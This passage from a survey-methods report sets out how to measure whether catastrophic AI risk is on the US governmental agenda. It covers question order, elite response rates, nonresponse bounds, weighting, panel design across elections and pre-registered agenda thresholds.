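The first question comes before any mention of AI so that, as under Kingdon's rule, AI risk counts only if the respondent volunteers it. The question is also open-ended, which senior people tend to prefer. *Exploring Elite Political Attitudes* (Aberbach, Chesney and Rockman, 1975) describes interviews with American administrators and members of Congress in 1970 and 1971. One administrator, asked whether conflict or consensus better described society, complained of being "caught on the horns of a choice". Aberbach, Chesney and Rockman still thought fixed questions were better for specific facts and recollections,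 so questions 3 to 8 ask about particular events.

Questions about what an office has done come before question 9, which asks what the respondent believes, because someone who has just called AI a catastrophic danger may be embarrassed to admit that her office has done nothing about it. Aberbach and colleagues similarly separated related questions in case respondents tried to make their answers consistent. This order could still bias answers to question 9, since several questions about hearings and briefings may make the danger seem more real. Asking half the respondents question 9 first could test for this, but with 60 people in each half, a difference smaller than about 18 percentage points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

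Questions 4 and 10 are about the same five colleagues, whose work the respondent should know fairly well. If respondents say that 40 per cent of their colleagues have spent an hour on AI risk, but only 15 per cent of respondents report any work in their own offices, some of them are probably guessing about their colleagues. The colleagues may also be busier or more senior than the respondents. The figure for respondents' own offices is safer to use, and the figure for colleagues can be used to track whether attention is rising or falling.

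Question 8 asks for a date because insiders can be poor forecasters, and a researcher can check a date against the official calendar. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025) asked 85 senior congressional staff which laws Congress was likely to pass in 2026. A quarter thought Congress was likely to override state AI rules, including 38 per cent of Republicans but only 11 per cent of Democrats. The gap suggests that respondents' hopes affected their forecasts. In the same survey, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass 2025* (2025), 76 per cent expected Democrats to win the House and 90 per cent expected Republicans to keep the Senate, but Democrats won both chambers.

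The researchers would use answers to questions 5 and 6 only as leads, and would have to find the speech, vote or letter in the public record before scoring a public position.

### Reaching leaders and knowing who answered

Interviewers in Washington once got most of the senior people they contacted to talk to them. Aberbach and colleagues interviewed 126 of the 144 administrators they contacted, or 87.5 per cent, and achieved a 70 per cent response rate in Congress. *Conducting quantitative studies with the participation of political elites* (Vis and Stolwijk, 2020) reports that some more recent postal and online surveys of state legislators and members of Congress had response rates of only about 10 per cent.

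Much of the difference may come from the method. Vis and Stolwijk compared 342 surveys of politicians in 58 countries between 1987 and 2017. After controlling for country, survey project and type of politician, they found that response rates were 23 percentage points lower online than face to face, and 21 points lower on paper. They found no general decline over time. Interviewers should therefore interview members of Congress and executives in person where possible. Staff and officials could answer by telephone, which still lets the interviewer control the order of the questions. The survey should use the same method for a given group in every wave.

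The researchers whom Vis and Stolwijk consulted recommended that a senior academic send the first letter and that a telephone call follow. They said two or three reminders are normal, though some teams have contacted one politician as many as nine times. A party leader's support can help persuade members to take part, but if the leader refuses, the whole party may decline. They also advised against asking in December or during election campaigns. For an American survey, March and early July would avoid both.

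An invitation letter about "catastrophic risks from AI" would attract people who already worry about them. The letter could instead truthfully describe a survey of policy priorities that includes detailed questions about one technology. It should also be brief, because a politician sent a long technical explanation may pass it to a staff specialist.

Staff may answer for a politician even if nobody asks them to, and they may use a chatbot to do it. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that someone in Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office had pasted a chatbot's reply, including its time stamp, into the public record of the annual defence bill. Luna said that most staff used such tools. If an aide gave question 1 to a chatbot, the answer could be a sensible list of problems that the office had never worked on. This is another reason to ask the questions aloud. The interviewer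 should also record whether the office-holder or an aide answered.

Researchers can openly ask aides what their employers think. Punchbowl News asked staff in April 2025 whether "the member of Congress you work for" supported new tariffs, and every Democratic respondent said the member opposed them. Aides are unlikely to be wrong about such a prominent party dispute. On AI risk, they may never have heard the member express a view, and may report their own instead. Staff answers should therefore count only towards the figures for staff. Where members and their aides both take part, comparing their answers would show how well aides know their employers' views.

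Every respondent would need the same protections as company executives: confidentiality, and no published results for groups of fewer than five. The researchers could keep names in a separate file at a university so they could still link each person's answers across waves.

Respondents will also want to know who is paying. The Long-Term Future Fund, which finances work on risks from AI, paid for the local officials' survey, and Penta sells its research and advice to companies. Neither fact shows that the results are wrong, but a leader who distrusts the sponsor may refuse to take part, and a sponsor can influence which questions the researchers ask. A university funded by several sponsors with different views on regulation would face less of both problems. It should name the funders in the invitation and publish the full questionnaire.

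### How far the results could mislead

If 30 per cent of the 400 invited leaders took part, there would be 120 respondents. Interviewing in person should help to reach that figure, since face-to-face surveys had the highest response rates in Vis and Stolwijk's comparison. Suppose that 20 per cent of respondents recognise AI risk in the first wave and 35 per cent do in the second, and that the two waves contain different people. For two random samples, the standard error of the difference is

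**√(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 120 + 0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 120) ≈ 0.057**

The rise of 0.15 is therefore about 2.6 standard errors. If nothing had changed among leaders as a whole, chance would produce a difference that large less than once in 100 pairs of surveys.

With 40 respondents in each wave, the same rise would be six people, from eight to 14. The standard error is about 0.098, so the rise is only 1.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a change this large about one time in eight. A finding about congressional staff alone would rest on roughly this many respondents, so only very large changes within one group could be distinguished from chance.

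This is also a reason to keep the questionnaire short. Hatz and colleagues saved time by showing each official only five of 15 policy proposals, chosen at random. They had more than 1,000 respondents, so each proposal still received over 300 answers. Doing the same with 120 leaders would leave about 40 answers per proposal.

People who decline to take part could cause a much larger error. Suppose 120 of the 400 respond, and 72 of them, or 60 per cent, recognise AI risk. If none of the other 280 recognises it, the true share is 72 out of 400, or 18 per cent. If all of them do, it is 352 out of 400, or 88 per cent. The cut-off between a score of 1 and a score of 2 is a quarter, so the score for recognition could be either.

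A higher response rate narrows the range. If 60 per cent of respondents still recognised the risk, a response rate of 70 per cent, like the one in Congress in 1971, would put the true share between 42 and 72 per cent. A response rate of about 42 per cent would keep the lowest possible share at a quarter, so the survey could determine the score without ideal participation.

The extremes are very unlikely, and low response rates do not always produce biased results. Vis and Stolwijk describe an experiment with American state legislators in which about 30 per cent answered by post and 10 per cent online, yet both samples were representative. But a sample can match the legislature on party and age and still contain too many people who worry about AI. The researchers could check for this by searching the public statements of everyone they invited. If 20 per cent of respondents had spoken about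 AI risk but only 4 per cent of those who declined had, the survey would probably overstate concern.

The mix of respondents can also change the headline figure. Suppose the 120 people answered as follows:

| Group | Invited | Responded | Recognise AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of Congress | 80 | 10 | 2 (20%) |
| Congressional staff | 120 | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| Federal officials | 80 | 25 | 10 (40%) |
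| State legislators | 80 | 15 | 3 (20%) |
| AI company executives | 40 | 20 | 15 (75%) |

Exactly half of the respondents recognise AI risk, but executives and staff were much more willing to take part than legislators. Weighting each group by its share of the invitations lowers the figure to about 42 per cent. One could also reasonably give members of Congress half of the total weight, because they pass the laws, and split the rest equally among the other four groups. The figure would then be 34 per cent.

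None of these weightings is the only correct one, so the researchers should choose one before the first wave, keep it, and also publish each group's result. Weighting cannot make up for missing respondents. When members of Congress count for half, one member changing her answer moves the overall figure by five percentage points.

Even a good random sample may need weights. In both years, the county officials who answered CivicPulse came from places with a median population of 42,360, compared with 25,750 for all county officials. Hatz and colleagues used weights in their statistical models but reported unweighted percentages.

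Changing a question can also break a survey's trend line. Punchbowl News reported that 16 per cent of K Street leaders surveyed in October 2025 expected a stronger economy, as did 23 per cent of congressional staff surveyed in November. The respondents were different, and the October question compared 2025 with 2024 while the November question was about the year ahead, so the increase may not reflect any rise in optimism.

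### When an election replaces the respondents

A panel survey, which questions the same people in each wave, can detect smaller changes than one that draws a fresh sample, because differences between the people sampled do not affect the comparison. In the example with 40 respondents, suppose the same 40 people answered both times, and six began to recognise AI risk while nobody stopped. The probability that all six changes would go in the same direction by chance is one in 32. With two separate samples, chance could easily explain a rise of six people.

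But following the same people becomes misleading when some of them leave office. Suppose all 80 members of Congress on the list take part before an election, and 16 of them recognise AI risk. Twenty then lose their seats, including two of the 16. Nobody who stays changes their mind, but 14 of the 20 newcomers recognise the risk.

| Whom the second wave covers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The same 80 people, in or out of office | 16 of 80 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
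| The 60 who kept their seats | 14 of 60 (23%) | 14 of 60 (23%) |
| Whoever now holds the 80 seats | 16 of 80 (20%) | 28 of 80 (35%) |

The table correctly shows that nobody was persuaded (first two rows) and that more members of Congress now recognise the danger (third row). The third row matters most for measuring the agenda, because former members no longer vote or hold hearings. Surveying a new sample each time would also have revealed the increase, but not where it came from.

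The survey should therefore follow offices, interviewing whoever holds each post at the time and linking the answers of those who held it in an earlier round to the answers they gave then. The researchers could then report how much of any change came from new officeholders and how much from people changing their minds. The local officials' survey could not do this because it drew a new sample each year.

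Respondents may also start to prepare for repeated interviews, as Kingdon's may have done. The researchers could add a few new offices to each wave and compare their answers with those of offices that had taken part before. Collecting enough new offices for a useful comparison would take several waves.

### What would count as being on the agenda

Hatz and colleagues filed their analysis plan before they looked at the results, and published a list of their later departures from it. A survey about a political cause especially needs such a plan, because almost any set of answers will contain one figure that campaigners can call a breakthrough and another that opponents can call a collapse.

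The standard used so far, a score of at least 1 on each of the four tests, is too easy to keep meeting for this purpose. Congress scores 1 on recognition if even one member is worried, so AI risk might never lose its status as a political issue. The survey needs stricter thresholds, which would apply to members of Congress and their staff together.

| Measure | On the governmental agenda | Off it |
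|---|---|---|
| Name AI risk in answer to question 1 | 10% or more | Under 5% |
| Report a hearing, briefing or staff assignment | 25% or more | Under 10% |
| Recognise the risk | 25% or more | Any level |
| Leaders with a position on a specific measure, confirmed in the record | 3 or more | Any number |
| Breadth | Contacts from both parties and at least two kinds of outside group | Any level |

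AI risk would count as on the agenda if it met every condition in the middle column in two consecutive waves. It would count as having dropped off if both measures of working time fell below the limits in the last column in two consecutive waves. Any other result would leave its status unchanged, or undecided if it had none yet. The limits are conventions. With about 60 respondents from Congress, 10 per cent is six people and 5 per cent is three, so a single wave could easily cross either limit by chance.

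Only the measures of working time can show that AI risk has left the agenda, because people seldom withdraw a belief or a public statement when they stop working on a problem. If half the respondents recognised the danger but only 3 per cent named it in answer to question 1 and 8 per cent reported any work on it, AI risk would not be on the agenda, even though many people in Congress were worried about it. If an election removed many of the worried members but committee staff kept drafting a bill, AI risk would still be on the agenda.

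A rise in mentions of AI would count only if the answers to the first two questions showed that respondents meant catastrophic misuse or loss of control. A rise only among committee leaders and their aides would count as attention among specialists until it also appeared in the randomly selected offices.

The survey would count AI risk as being on the decision agenda when a respondent named a measure and a date, and the official calendar confirmed both. This could happen in a wave when few other offices were paying attention. After the vote, the entry would return to "no".

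The researchers would also need to record what Congress had done before attention fell. If Congress had passed a law and assigned an agency to enforce it, many offices would reasonably move on, and their answers might look the same as if every bill had died in committee. In that case, the interviews with federal officials would be more likely to show continuing work.
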